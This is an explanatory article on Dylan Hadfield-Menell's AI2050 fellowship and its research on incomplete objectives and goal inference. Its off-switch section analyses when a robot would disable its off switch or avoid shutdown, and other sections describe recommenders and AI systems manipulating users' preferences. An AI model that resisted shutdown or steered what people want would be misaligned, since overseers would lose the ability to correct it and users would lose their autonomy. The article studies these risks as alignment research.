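# Dylan Hadfield-Menell's 2022 AI2050 Early Career Fellowship: Terms, Research and Place in the Programme

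## The award and its terms

Dylan Hadfield-Menell is a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he runs the Algorithmic Alignment Group. In November 2022 Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic initiative of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, named him one of the first fifteen Early Career Fellows of AI2050. AI2050 is the Schmidts' fellowship programme for research meant to make artificial intelligence (AI) beneficial to society by 2050. Its Early Career Fellowships go to postdoctoral researchers and to academics who do not yet have tenure. Hadfield-Menell's award, worth up to $300,000 over two years, supported work on AI systems that stay uncertain about what people want and can revise the set of goals they consider possible.

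Hadfield-Menell was an assistant professor when he received the fellowship. He had earned his first degree at MIT and his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, and joined MIT's Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science (EECS) in 2021. The department promoted him to associate professor, still without tenure, from 1 July 2025, according to MIT EECS's *Department of EECS announces 2025 promotions and appointments*. Some of the programme's pages still list him as an assistant professor.

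Hadfield-Menell works on AI alignment, which he describes on his MIT home page as work on ways to make AI systems act in keeping with what their users, and society more widely, want and value. One obstacle is the incomplete objective, a stated goal that leaves out things its author cares about. In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, an interview for the programme, he gave the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to suck up as much dirt as possible and tips dirt back onto a clean floor so that it can collect more. He thinks it unlikely, and perhaps impossible, that anyone could write down human values in full. An alternative is value learning, in which the system infers what people want from what they say and do, and keeps learning as it works.

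### AI2050 and its Hard Problems list

Schmidt Futures launched AI2050 in February 2022 with a five-year, $125 million commitment from Eric and Wendy Schmidt. In the launch announcement, Schmidt Futures promised awards for ambitious, often multidisciplinary work that is "typically hard to fund". Eric Schmidt and James Manyika conceived the programme together and co-chair it. Manyika had been an unpaid senior adviser to Schmidt Futures since 2019. He was also Google's new head of technology and society, and took on the AI2050 role in a personal capacity, as City AM reported in *Former Google boss launches $125m philanthropic fund to tackle AI issues*.

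The idea came in part from *The Age of AI*, a book by Schmidt, former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger and Dan Huttenlocher, dean of MIT's Schwarzman College of Computing. MIT EECS mentioned Huttenlocher's MIT connection in its notice of the award, *Connor Coley, Dylan Hadfield-Menell named AI2050 Early Career Fellows*.

The co-chairs built the programme around what they call its motivating question: "It's 2050. AI has turned out to be hugely beneficial to society ..." Fellows work backwards from that outcome to the problems people must have solved, and the opportunities they must have taken, to reach it.

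Manyika's published *Working List of Hard Problems in AI* guides the awards. It sets out ten problems, from the technical limits of current systems to what it means to be human in an age of AI. Manyika uses "solved" loosely, to include dramatic advances and enough progress to stay well ahead of a problem as AI develops. The third problem, alignment, concerns "safety and control, human alignment and compatibility with increasingly powerful and capable AI", and his examples include misspecified goals, human-machine cooperation and provably beneficial systems. Schmidt Sciences lists Hadfield-Menell's project under this problem. The wording dates from a June 2023 revision, seven months after his award, so it may have been different when the programme chose him.

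AI2050 has since moved from Schmidt Futures to Schmidt Sciences, another of the Schmidts' philanthropic organisations. When Schmidt Sciences (2024) announced the second group of Early Career Fellows in March 2024, it described itself as a new charitable organisation that had grown out of the core science work of Schmidt Futures. The programme kept its co-chairs and its motivating question, and *MIT affiliates named 2026 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Fellows* (Moore and Halpern, 2026) still describes both in the same terms. The move explains why Hadfield-Menell's later work credits Schmidt Sciences, although Schmidt Futures made the award.

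### The 2022 terms

Schmidt Futures announced the fellowships on 8 November 2022, in *Fifteen Early Career Fellows Selected to Solve Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence*. The fifteen fellows worked at ten universities and one national laboratory. Each could receive up to $300,000 over two years, and the programme set aside up to $4 million for the group. Fellows also gained access to Schmidt Futures' network of researchers and other experts. Schmidt Futures undertook to share the outputs of the research publicly in the following years.

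Fifteen awards at the full $300,000 would have cost $4.5 million, half a million dollars more than the $4 million allocated. Unless the programme later raised its allocation, some fellows must have received less than the maximum, and the average award was at most about $267,000. Individual awards could still have varied widely. For example, thirteen fellows could have received the full amount, leaving $100,000 for the other two to share. A full award would have been 0.24% of the Schmidts' $125 million commitment to AI2050.

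Neither of Schmidt Sciences' two pages on Hadfield-Menell states the exact amount of his award. His AI2050 profile describes the project but gives no end date, and his entry among Schmidt Sciences' awardees gives the year, programme and university. A search on the grant number finds no public listing. The funder's tax filings may contain the figure.

*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) credits an AI2050 Early Career Fellowship, grant G-22-64505, with funding the contributions of two of its four authors, Rachel Ma and Hadfield-Menell. The "22" presumably refers to the year of the award. A two-year term counted from the announcement would have ended in November 2024, and the paper first appeared in August 2025. This is weak evidence of an extension, because researchers often publish work after its funding ends, and the grant's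 start date is not public.

In *Humility by Design*, a profile in Schmidt Sciences' 2025 Impact Report, Hadfield-Menell said in general terms that the fellowship supported graduate students, paid for computing for large-scale experiments and gave him the "freedom to pursue unconventional directions in AI safety". He also credited it with speeding up, at a critical moment, his research on a method for inferring a user's goals during a conversation.

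This is a grantee's account in his funder's own publicity. It gives no figures, so the split between people and computing is unknown. The paper's acknowledgement supports one part of the account, since it shows that the grant paid for a colleague's work as well as Hadfield-Menell's. The claim about freedom fits AI2050's stated aim of backing research that other funders avoid, but it is harder to check because he did not name a project he would have had to drop without the fellowship.

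### How AI2050 chose its fellows

Researchers cannot apply for an AI2050 fellowship. Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community*, the programme's current list of award holders, describes a "closed nomination process" for both early career and senior awards, and the general description of AI2050 repeats the rule. The programme looks for bold work on the hard problems, often across disciplines and difficult to fund elsewhere. Schmidt Sciences does not identify the nominators or explain how it ranks nominees in either place. Outsiders therefore cannot compare the fifteen successful candidates of 2022 with a pool of applicants, or compare the fellowship's success rate with those of other research grants.

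Less is documented about how fellows were selected in 2022. Schmidt Futures already planned to work from nominations at the February launch, when it promised to publish more about its "nomination approach" in the coming months. It also set up an expert group to help find and support the programme's work, and first invited people who had collaborated on the Hard Problems list or written for a forthcoming issue of the journal *Daedalus* on AI and society. There is no record of whether members of that group nominated anyone. The November announcement does not describe the selection process.

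The best evidence of who made the final choice is City AM's launch report, according to which Schmidt and Manyika made the funding decisions together. By March 2024 Schmidt Sciences was referring to a "rigorous process" that picked 15 to 20 early career researchers a year, but it did not describe the stages. It is reasonable to suppose that Hadfield-Menell was selected through a nomination, though the evidence does not establish that the 2022 round followed today's closed procedure in every respect.

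### Later changes to the terms

The second group of Early Career Fellows received the same terms as the first, up to $300,000 each over two years. The programme set aside $5.5 million for the nineteen fellows, whose awards would have cost $5.7 million at the maximum. This came closer to covering full awards than the first group's allocation had.

From the third round onwards, the programme announced a single sum for early career and senior fellows together. In December 2024, Schmidt Sciences (2024) still offered two years of funding. This increased to three years for the 2025 fellows, as Manning (2025) reported in *Schmidt Sciences Awards Early Career Fellowships to Michael Albergo, Melanie Weber*. The 2026 round also offered three years, according to Kohlhaas (2026) in *Three SCS Faculty Members Named 2026 AI2050 Early Career Fellows*.

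| Cohort | Fellows sharing the sum | Announced sum | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 15 early career | up to $4 million | 2 years | Schmidt Futures |
| 2023 | 19 early career | up to $5.5 million | 2 years | Schmidt Sciences |
| 2024 | 20 early career, 5 senior | up to $12 million | 2 years | Schmidt Sciences |
| 2025 | 21 early career, 7 senior | more than $18 million | 3 years | Manning |
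| 2026 | 22 early career, 6 senior | up to $16 million | 3 years | Kohlhaas |

Spread evenly over each cohort, the 2024 sum comes to $240,000 per fellow per year, the 2025 sum to about $214,000 and the 2026 sum to about $190,000. The larger totals therefore do not mean that each fellow has more to spend in a year. These averages mix two kinds of award, and the announcements do not give the early career share, so they cannot be compared directly with the maximum of $150,000 a year for a 2022 fellow. The later fellows clearly gained a third year, which matters to a laboratory that spends its grant on graduate students, because their degrees usually take longer than two years.

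According to Kohlhaas, the 2026 fellows attend an annual gathering and may receive additional funding for collaborations and computing. Beyond the grant, the 2022 announcement mentioned only the network. The programme's current pages describe a three-year term, but the term announced for Hadfield-Menell and the other 2022 fellows was two years.

### Criticism of the Schmidts' influence

Eric Schmidt's philanthropy has drawn criticism for its influence on US government AI policy. Politico reported that Schmidt Futures indirectly paid the salary of an official who later became chief of staff of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and had similar arrangements for other staff. Winters (2022) discussed this reporting in *Playing Both Sides*, an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, and objected that Schmidt was shaping federal AI policy while heavily invested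 in AI companies. *Working the Refs*, by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, made a similar criticism of a scheme run by the Federation of American Scientists, with Schmidt as a main benefactor, that had placed at least 24 fellows in government posts. It argued that many of those posts matched Schmidt's private financial interests.

Schmidt Futures replied that it had supported the White House staff through a "talent hub" that the Federation of American Scientists set up in 2021. This reply describes how the money was routed but does not address the objection that a private investor in AI should not help pay the people who advise on it.

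These complaints are about government staffing and bear on AI2050 only indirectly, though *Eric Schmidt*, a critical 2026 profile by the Revolving Door Project, lists the fellowship and its $125 million pledge alongside the salary payments. A similar concern could apply to research, because an investor in AI companies and a Google executive lead a programme that funds academics to study the risks of AI, and one of them compiled the list of problems it funds. That gives the co-chairs a say in which questions get money, but it is not evidence that they influenced Hadfield-Menell's findings. AI2050's policy of publishing the work it supports as open source lets other researchers check the results.

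## The research problem: machines with incomplete objectives

According to Schmidt Sciences' project page, Hadfield-Menell was to build AI systems that "manage uncertainty about rewards and adapt the support of the reward distribution" in step with each system's ability to influence the world.

A reward function is a rule that scores outcomes and so defines what an AI system should pursue. A system with reward uncertainty spreads probability over several rules that might be right. The support of that distribution is the set of rules with a probability above zero. A system adapts its support when it adds a rule it had left out or removes one.

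The phrase about influence is less clear, and Schmidt Sciences does not explain it. It plausibly means that a system should consider more possible goals as it becomes more capable, because it can then damage more of the things people care about. It could also refer to influence over people, whose wishes may change because of what the system does. The page also includes a question about the system's own values: what happens when AI agents "evolve their judgment over time", as people do when they grow up? It gives no method or measure of success, so the best guide to the project is the work Hadfield-Menell had already published.

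### Why objectives are incomplete, and what that costs

Economists and lawyers have long studied a similar problem in contracts. A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it does not cover a hurricane that destroys the crop. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compared the reasons for such gaps with the reasons designers misstate rewards. Designers cannot think of every circumstance, and covering more of them costs time and money. Current methods also cannot teach a machine everything that matters. Designers may also leave gaps on purpose because they expect to revise the reward later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

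Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrated the point with a robot that earns rewards for carrying boxes across a room. If someone puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward function includes nothing about vases. A human mover whose contract also left out vases would walk around it, since law and custom add unwritten terms to the agreement. A fixed rule against breaking vases would not solve the problem, because the boxes might hold urgently needed medical equipment, or the vase might be sacred. They therefore conjectured that any robust solution would have to draw on norms outside the reward function.

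The harm done by leaving something out of a machine's objective depends on the circumstances. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled a person who cares about several features of the world and a robot whose objective covers only some of them. The features compete for limited resources. In one example, the designer of a content recommender cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four scores can total at most 100. The designer tells the system to maximise revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure than community well-being.

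Suppose no score can fall below zero. The best outcome is then a score of 5 on every feature, a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement pushes both to about 7.1 and lets the other two fall to zero, for a total of about 14.1. If the platform began with 4 on every feature, a total of 16, the system has made things worse.

The floor at zero limits the damage in this example. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the conditions under which damage has no limit, so that pursuing any fixed, incomplete objective eventually pushes the person's utility below any level one cares to name:

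- Moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every utility level *u*, the set of feasible states worth at least *u* is compact (closed and bounded).
- At least one omitted feature can fall low enough for its loss to outweigh the gains elsewhere.

The theorem also assumes that the robot keeps optimizing its stated objective until it can gain no more. In the recommender example, utility rises at first and falls only later, so a short trial could make a harmful objective look like a success.

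Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examined two remedies. The robot could leave every omitted feature unchanged, but this is hard when nobody has a full list of them. Or the person could keep revising the objective to cover whatever she cares about most at the time. This guarantees improvement up to a point, if the robot wastes no resources and does not change the world faster than she can react. A faster or more powerful system needs more frequent corrections, which makes this remedy the closest precedent for the project statement's phrase about influence.

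### Learning a goal that only the person knows

Inverse reinforcement learning, an established technique for value learning, infers a reward function from someone's behaviour. A robot should not adopt that function as its own, because seeing someone make coffee should not lead it to want coffee itself. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed a game in which the person and the robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function. Researchers now call this kind of model an assistance game.

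The person has a reason to teach the robot, because both players gain when it understands the goal. In one of the paper's examples, she makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that took this to mean she preferred paperclips would make 90 more, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot can infer that she is nearly indifferent and make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore gives her 0.04 less from her own items but 3.2 more from the robot's.

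The game depends on the strong assumption that the person's goal comes from a fixed set of possibilities, that both players know how likely each one is, and that the goal never changes. Someone therefore has to list the possible goals before the robot starts to learn.

Even a written reward function can serve as evidence of its designer's goal. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who trains a robot to prefer dirt paths to grass and forgets that it might meet lava. The training environment contains no lava, so a reward that penalised lava would produce the same behaviour there as one that ignored it. Her choice of reward therefore does not show whether she wants the robot to avoid lava. A robot that reasons this way allows for both possibilities, plans for the worse one and goes around the lava.

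In simulated grid worlds, robots that used this method entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. The advantage shrank when the engineer's reward relied on a classifier that sorted all terrain into the familiar types. Planning for the worst case also makes the robot avoid anything unfamiliar, even a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that dealing with this would require asking the designer follow-up questions.

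### The off-switch game

Reward uncertainty also affects whether a machine will let people switch it off. A machine that is sure of its goal has a reason to disable its off switch, since it cannot reach the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but is unsure whether a particular action would help her. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide.

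Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and -10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 - 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off yields 0. If the robot defers to a person who never errs, she allows the action only when it is good, which yields 6 on average. If she errs with probability *e*, she blocks some good actions and allows some bad ones, so the average becomes 6(1 - *e*) - 4*e*, or 6 - 10*e*.

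| Chance that the person errs | Value of deferring | Value of acting at once | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 2 | Defer |
| 10% | 5 | 2 | Defer |
| 30% | 3 | 2 | Defer |
| 40% | 2 | 2 | Equal |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | Act |

The robot would be wrong 40% of the time if it acted without deferring, so deferring is best whenever the person errs less often than that. A robot that was 95% sure the action was right would defer only to someone who erred less than 5% of the time. A robot that was completely sure would gain nothing by deferring, and would do worse if the person could err.

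Schmidt Sciences' introduction to its 2024 interview with Hadfield-Menell gets this result wrong. It presents convincing the AI that the human is perfectly rational, and will never use the switch in error, as the only solution to the game. That condition applies to a robot that is certain what the person wants. An uncertain robot can defer to people who make mistakes, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss in a section of their paper. The introduction's account leaves out the role of uncertainty, which is the subject of the fellowship project.

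A robot creates the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, because overconfidence makes it hard to correct and underconfidence makes it of little use. Deference can also be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

The result also depends on two conditions, which *The Veto Variable* (2026) restates: the machine must have well-calibrated uncertainty and must treat human intervention as good evidence of what people want. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) objected that an AI agent might not value learning, or might doubt that it would learn people's actual preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledged that if the robot can learn about the goal in some other way, it may do better to disable the switch, collect the information and then decide for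 itself.

A more serious limit appears when the machine has information the person lacks. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) showed that even a machine serving a perfectly rational person may do best by sometimes avoiding shutdown. Stuart Russell, who helped develop the original game, also worked on this version.

In their example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system its code is written for. The four combinations are equally likely. Matching code has a payoff of 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. New code crashes the old system, for a payoff of −5, while old code fails harmlessly on the new system, for a payoff of −1.

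If the assistant always asks permission, the user does best by refusing on the old system and agreeing on the new one, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75, but the user can no longer stop some of the assistant's actions.

If the assistant could tell her everything it had observed, she could safely make every decision. Partial fixes are less dependable. Garber and colleagues found cases where giving the person more information, or allowing limited communication, made the machine defer less. This matters because advanced systems are likely to know things their overseers do not.

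### Why the support matters

All these methods work only if the machine considers the right goal as a possibility. Suppose a cleaning robot assigns a 1% probability to the goal "clean the floor, but do not break the vase". Its owner shouts when it approaches the vase, and a shout is 20 times as likely if she cares about the vase as if she does not. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, one shout raises the probability to about 17%, a second to 80% and a third to nearly 99%.

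If the robot starts with a probability of zero, no amount of shouting from its owner can change it. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability by the strength of the evidence, and zero multiplied by anything is zero. The robot would have to attribute her shouting to something else, such as the noise of its motor.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised this weakness in inverse reward design. They did not expect the method to work well unless the robot's initial beliefs (its prior) gave some weight to a reward close to the true one. The same weakness undermines the off-switch result, because a robot that is certain an action is harmless has nothing to gain from asking. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) showed more generally that if a robot's prior or reward model is wrong, its beliefs may never settle on the truth and its incentive to obey a shutdown command can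 vanish.

The same gap does more harm as the robot's reach increases. A robot that only sweeps the floor can knock over one vase, but one with an arm can knock everything off the shelves. In the terms of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, a longer reach lets a feature omitted from the objective fall further. This does not require a sudden leap in machine intelligence. In the 2024 interview, Hadfield-Menell doubted the idea of an "intelligence explosion", though he did not rule it out, and expected improvement to build up across many organisations rather than within a single machine.

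Designers cannot avoid the problem by including every possible goal from the start. Carey noted that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is computationally intractable, and a robot that plans for the worst case would find some reason to avoid almost everything. A more practical system would start with a manageable set of goals and add others when evidence fits none of them. This is probably what the project statement means by adapting the support. Hadfield-Menell's later work on open-universe assistance games addresses the same problem.

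### Systems that can change what people want

In the 2024 interview, Schmidt Sciences describes the project differently, saying it uses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from feedback on its attempts, to model situations where AI can manipulate people. The aim is to find conditions sufficient to make AI systems safe and beneficial. This fits the project statement if influence over the world includes influence over people, though Schmidt Sciences does not make that connection.

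Hadfield-Menell explained what he meant by "safe" with his robot vacuum example, which his 2016 paper credits to a textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig. A vacuum that dumps dirt is probably worse than no vacuum. He usually measures safety against having no robot, so even a badly specified system should leave people no worse off than they would be without one. A system is beneficial if it also adds value as a teammate in an assistance game.

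He connected manipulation with informed consent, a principle he associated with the Belmont Report, the 1979 ethical framework for research on human subjects in the United States. People cannot consent to influence they do not know about. An AI system will use any statistical pattern that helps it reach its objective, so he said designers should expect it to act in ways that people would call manipulative unless they penalise manipulation.

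Hadfield-Menell had already applied a similar baseline to recommender systems. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered systems that gain engagement by making users' tastes easier to satisfy. They trained a model on past interactions to predict how a new recommender would change those tastes, then compared the prediction with how tastes would change under random recommendations, a rough stand-in for having no recommender.

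On the researchers' measure, a recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 35% worse than one that optimised only for the next step. The next-step recommender scored 40% worse than one penalised for shifting users' preferences. The users were simulated, so the experiment shows that the method can detect such shifts, but not how common they are on real platforms. The method also penalises some harmless changes, because people's tastes can improve in ways that random recommendations would not produce.

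Learning a person's preferences is not enough when those preferences can change. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) gave the example of Bob, who does not want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories. If it does so anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. The first exposure scores -100 by his original preferences, and each later one scores +100 by his new preferences. A system that maximises his total satisfaction across rounds will therefore show him conspiracy theories if it expects at least three rounds, even though he originally objected to them.

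Relying on Bob's initial preferences prevents this only if he starts out uninterested in conspiracies. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the system will keep him one, even if he later starts to change his mind. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count, and each either risked unwanted influence or was so cautious that the system could do nothing in many settings.

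This complicates the "no robot" baseline, because a system's influence may change whether people think they are worse off. One of the eight approaches requires every version of the person to judge the outcome at least as good as if the system had done nothing, and in Bob's case only doing nothing meets that requirement.

Reward uncertainty does not remove the difficulty. Carroll and colleagues found no neat solution even when they assumed that the system knew every set of preferences a person might come to have and how each would arise. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) finds that alignment methods still tend to treat preferences as fixed. User satisfaction is a poor check because, according to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), it cannot show whether a system has respected people's choices or shaped what they want. Designers who want a system to act at all therefore have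 to decide which changes in people's preferences are acceptable.

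## What the grant produced: inferring goals from conversation

The main research result that credits the fellowship is *Open-Universe Assistance Games*, a paper on inferring a user's goals during a conversation. Rachel Ma, Jingyi Qu, Andreea Bobu and Hadfield-Menell released it in August 2025, and later revised and retitled it. The Algorithmic Alignment Group's publication list includes a forerunner by the same four researchers, *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, from October 2024. The work was therefore under way within two years of the award, so the later paper's date is weak evidence that AI2050 extended the grant.

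The paper presents a formal model, the open-universe assistance game, in which a person's goals can change. It also presents GOOD (GOals from Open-ended Dialogue), a method that uses language models to propose, prune and rank a user's possible goals.

### From one fixed goal to a changing set

In a standard assistance game, the person has one hidden goal, which never changes and comes from a list fixed in advance. Ma and colleagues replace that goal, θ, with a set of goals {θ¹, θ², …} that can grow, shrink and change at every step. The reward is the number of current goals the system has satisfied, instead of 1 for satisfying the single goal and 0 otherwise.

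The term "open-universe" comes from earlier models of agents that do not know how many objects are around them. Such an agent, when shopping, does not know in advance what a shop stocks. Ma and colleagues apply the same idea to what the shopper wants.

In the running example, a shopper starts with the goal "buy cake ingredients", which becomes "vanilla cake for 12" after some conversation. The shopper adds "no dairy" in response to a clarifying question, and may later name particular brands or mention what is already in the kitchen. The agent tracks how likely each goal is and removes a goal once the cart satisfies it.

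An agent in this game can adapt its support, as the fellowship's project statement proposed, but the new model does not tie that adaptation to the system's influence on the world.

The added freedom also makes exact calculation impractical, because a goal can be anything a person can put into words. Ma and colleagues offer GOOD as an approximation and "make no claims of optimality or convergence", meaning they do not guarantee that the agent will choose the best action or that its beliefs will settle on the right goals.

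### How GOOD works

GOOD works in rounds, up to 30 per task in the experiments. Each candidate is a goal set, a short list of things the user may want. In the fuller version of the method, a round goes as follows:

1. A language model reads the conversation and the current candidates, then writes several new goal sets of up to eight items each. These can include goals that the user has implied but not stated.
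2. A language model removes sets that have become irrelevant, unreasonable, unsafe or repetitive.
3. A language model compares pairs of the remaining sets and picks the one that better represents what the user wants. It can also call a tie, with both sets equally likely or equally unlikely.
4. GOOD converts each set's wins and losses into an estimated win rate, and sorts the sets into certain and uncertain ones.
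5. A language model sees both groups along with the conversation, and decides whether to act, ask the user something, or do both.

One candidate, a placeholder for some other, undefined goal, always stays on the list. It should win a comparison when the alternative looks unlikely, so the agent can register that none of the other candidates fit. A simpler version of GOOD skips the tournament and asks a language model for the most likely set.

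In the tournament, the winning set gains two win points and the losing set gains two loss points. In a tie, each set gains one win point if both are likely, or one loss point if both are unlikely. GOOD then adds 1 to each set's win and loss totals to get α and β, the parameters of a Beta distribution, which is a standard way to describe uncertainty about a success rate. The mean is α/(α + β) and the variance is αβ/((α + β)²(α + β + 1)). A set counts as certain if its mean is at least 0.85 and its variance is at most 0.02.

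Suppose the shopper has asked for a vanilla cake for 12 and ruled out dairy. GOOD has three candidate sets, A, B and C, and compares each pair once. A beats both B and C, and B beats C.

| Goal set | Win points | Loss points | α | β | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: vanilla cake for 12, no dairy | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.020 |
| B: vanilla cake for 12 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.036 |
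| C: chocolate cake for 12 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.17 | 0.020 |

Set A has won every comparison but still doesn't meet the 0.85 threshold, so the agent should ask another question before it buys anything. A third win would raise A's mean to 0.875 and cut its variance to about 0.012, which is enough to qualify. A set that loses once needs eight wins to qualify.

These win rates are not the probabilities that each set is right. The three means add up to 1.5, and several sets can qualify at once. The variance depends on how many comparisons the language model has made, not on how much the user has revealed. If GOOD generated more poor alternatives for A to beat, A would look more certain even if the shopper had said nothing new.

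GOOD also has a practical weakness in long conversations, because it clears its list of goals if the text exceeds the language model's input limit.

### Tests in shopping, robotics and coding

Ma and colleagues tested GOOD on 35 user profiles. Ten involved shopping for a cake or a dinner, ten involved a robot in a simulated home, and ten involved writing Python functions. The other five came from a benchmark of software problems reported on the code-sharing site GitHub.

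A language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user, with a written profile and an instruction not to reveal its preferences too quickly. One profile describes Zoe, a busy marketing manager with a nut allergy who loves lemon drizzle cake. The agent has to discover Zoe's preferences bit by bit, but they do not change during the conversation. The experiments therefore barely test the main novelty of the formal model, which is that a person's goals can change.

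The two baselines for GOOD were an agent that worked from the whole conversation and one that worked from a summary of it. Both could ask the user questions, but neither kept an explicit list of goals. Language-model judges scored each conversation out of 50, the agent's actions out of 25 and the final result out of 10.

In every domain, at least one configuration of GOOD matched or beat both baselines on the final result. The gaps were larger in robotics and coding than in shopping, where many different carts can suit the same person. GOOD cost slightly more per round and usually took more rounds, which raised the total cost and time. Ma and colleagues present the task scores and costs as graphs, without exact figures.

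"At least one configuration" is an easy standard to meet, because the researchers tried seven combinations of models and settings for GOOD but only one for each baseline. Even if the method makes no difference, the best of seven attempts is likely to beat a single attempt by chance. However, some of the seven used older models than the baselines did. All the agents ran on small versions of OpenAI's GPT models, so the results may not carry over to larger ones.

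The scoring can also hide serious mistakes. For Zoe's cart, the required ingredients count for 40% of the score, two groups of optional ingredients for 30%, and the absence of forbidden items, such as almonds, for the remaining 30%. A cart with one forbidden item still gets 3 out of 10 on the last part. So a cart with everything Zoe needs plus a bag of almonds would score 7.9, which rounds to 8 out of 10, despite her allergy.

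### Do people agree with the judges?

To check the automated judges, Ma and colleagues recruited human raters through Prolific, an online research platform. The raters scored shopping carts and the robot's actions for a subset of the profiles, following the same instructions given to a language-model judge. The table gives the average scores as percentages.

| Method | Shopping: people | Shopping: judge | Robot: people | Robot: judge |
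|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation, no goal list | 65.1 | 76.2 | 43.8 | 29.1 |
| GOOD with tournament | 74.8 | 81.6 | 63.5 | 75.9 |
| GOOD without tournament | 76.8 | 83.8 | 61.9 | 48.1 |

Ma and colleagues report a correlation between people and the judge of 0.99 for shopping and 0.85 for robotics. Both figures follow from the averages in the table, so each correlation is based on only three points, too few to show that the judge is a reliable substitute for people.

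The human scores are better evidence for GOOD than the correlations. People rated it 10 to 12 points above the baseline in shopping and 18 to 20 points above it in robotics, but they saw little difference between its two versions. On the robot tasks, the judge put the tournament version 28 points ahead of the simpler one, while people put it less than 2 points ahead. In shopping, the judge and the human raters both slightly preferred the simpler version. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from keeping a list of goals, and little from the elaborate ranking. The raters assessed finished work for simulated users, so none of them had used the agent for a goal of their own.

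### When the right goal is missing

The most informative experiment for the fellowship project tested ranking on its own, using 30 multiple-choice questions instead of conversations. In one version, Ma and colleagues gave the system 20 candidates, four rephrasings of each of the five possible answers. The candidates always included the right answer, and pairwise comparison identified it every time. Asking a language model directly for the most likely candidate, or for a probability for each one, identified it about 56% to 63% of the time.

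In the other version, the system had to choose from ten candidates generated from the question, with no guarantee that any was right. Pairwise comparison then scored 33%, and the other methods scored between 27% and 37%. The highest score came from a model that answered directly, without ranking candidates. With 30 questions, the gap between the best and worst methods is three answers.

Better ranking therefore helped only when the right answer was among the generated candidates. If pairwise comparison was as accurate on those candidates as on the rephrased ones, the right answer was missing about two-thirds of the time. The cleaning robot that assigns zero probability to its owner caring about the vase has the same problem.

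GOOD has an advantage over that robot because it can add candidates as the conversation continues. A shopper can also say "no dairy", whereas the ranking test had no user to supply a missing answer. The test's result is more worrying for preferences that people would not think to mention, which are the ones incomplete objectives tend to leave out.

### The funder's account

In its 2025 Impact Report, Schmidt Sciences wrote that Hadfield-Menell "proved that AI systems can track uncertainty about users' goals" by pausing to ask clarifying questions. "Proved" is too strong, because Ma and colleagues prove no theorem about GOOD and their evidence comes from small tests with simulated users. The results support a narrower claim, that agents with an explicit list of goals can match or outperform similar agents without one.

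The baselines could ask questions too, so the emphasis on asking them is also misleading. Unlike the baselines, GOOD kept a list of goals and used it to decide what to ask and when to act. It instructs a language model to act only on the goal sets that are certain, but nothing enforces that instruction. Schmidt Sciences therefore overstates what GOOD does when it says that the method makes agents act only once they have reduced their uncertainty.

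The users in the experiments were language models given fixed profiles and told to reveal their preferences slowly. Schmidt Sciences describes them as people who rarely arrived with a complete plan and who refined their preferences or changed course as they talked. That behaviour reflects how the researchers set up the simulation and is not evidence about how real users behave.

Schmidt Sciences also presents the research as a way to make agents safer and easier to correct. The closest evidence is an interpretability score, which measures how clearly a judge can trace each action to the agent's stated goals. GOOD scored far higher than the baselines, but the judge was told to treat a missing goal list as a failure, so the baselines were bound to do badly. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this gap is "expected by design". A readable list could well help people spot and fix an agent's mistakes,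 but the researchers leave studying such corrections to future work.

### Other research that credits the fellowship

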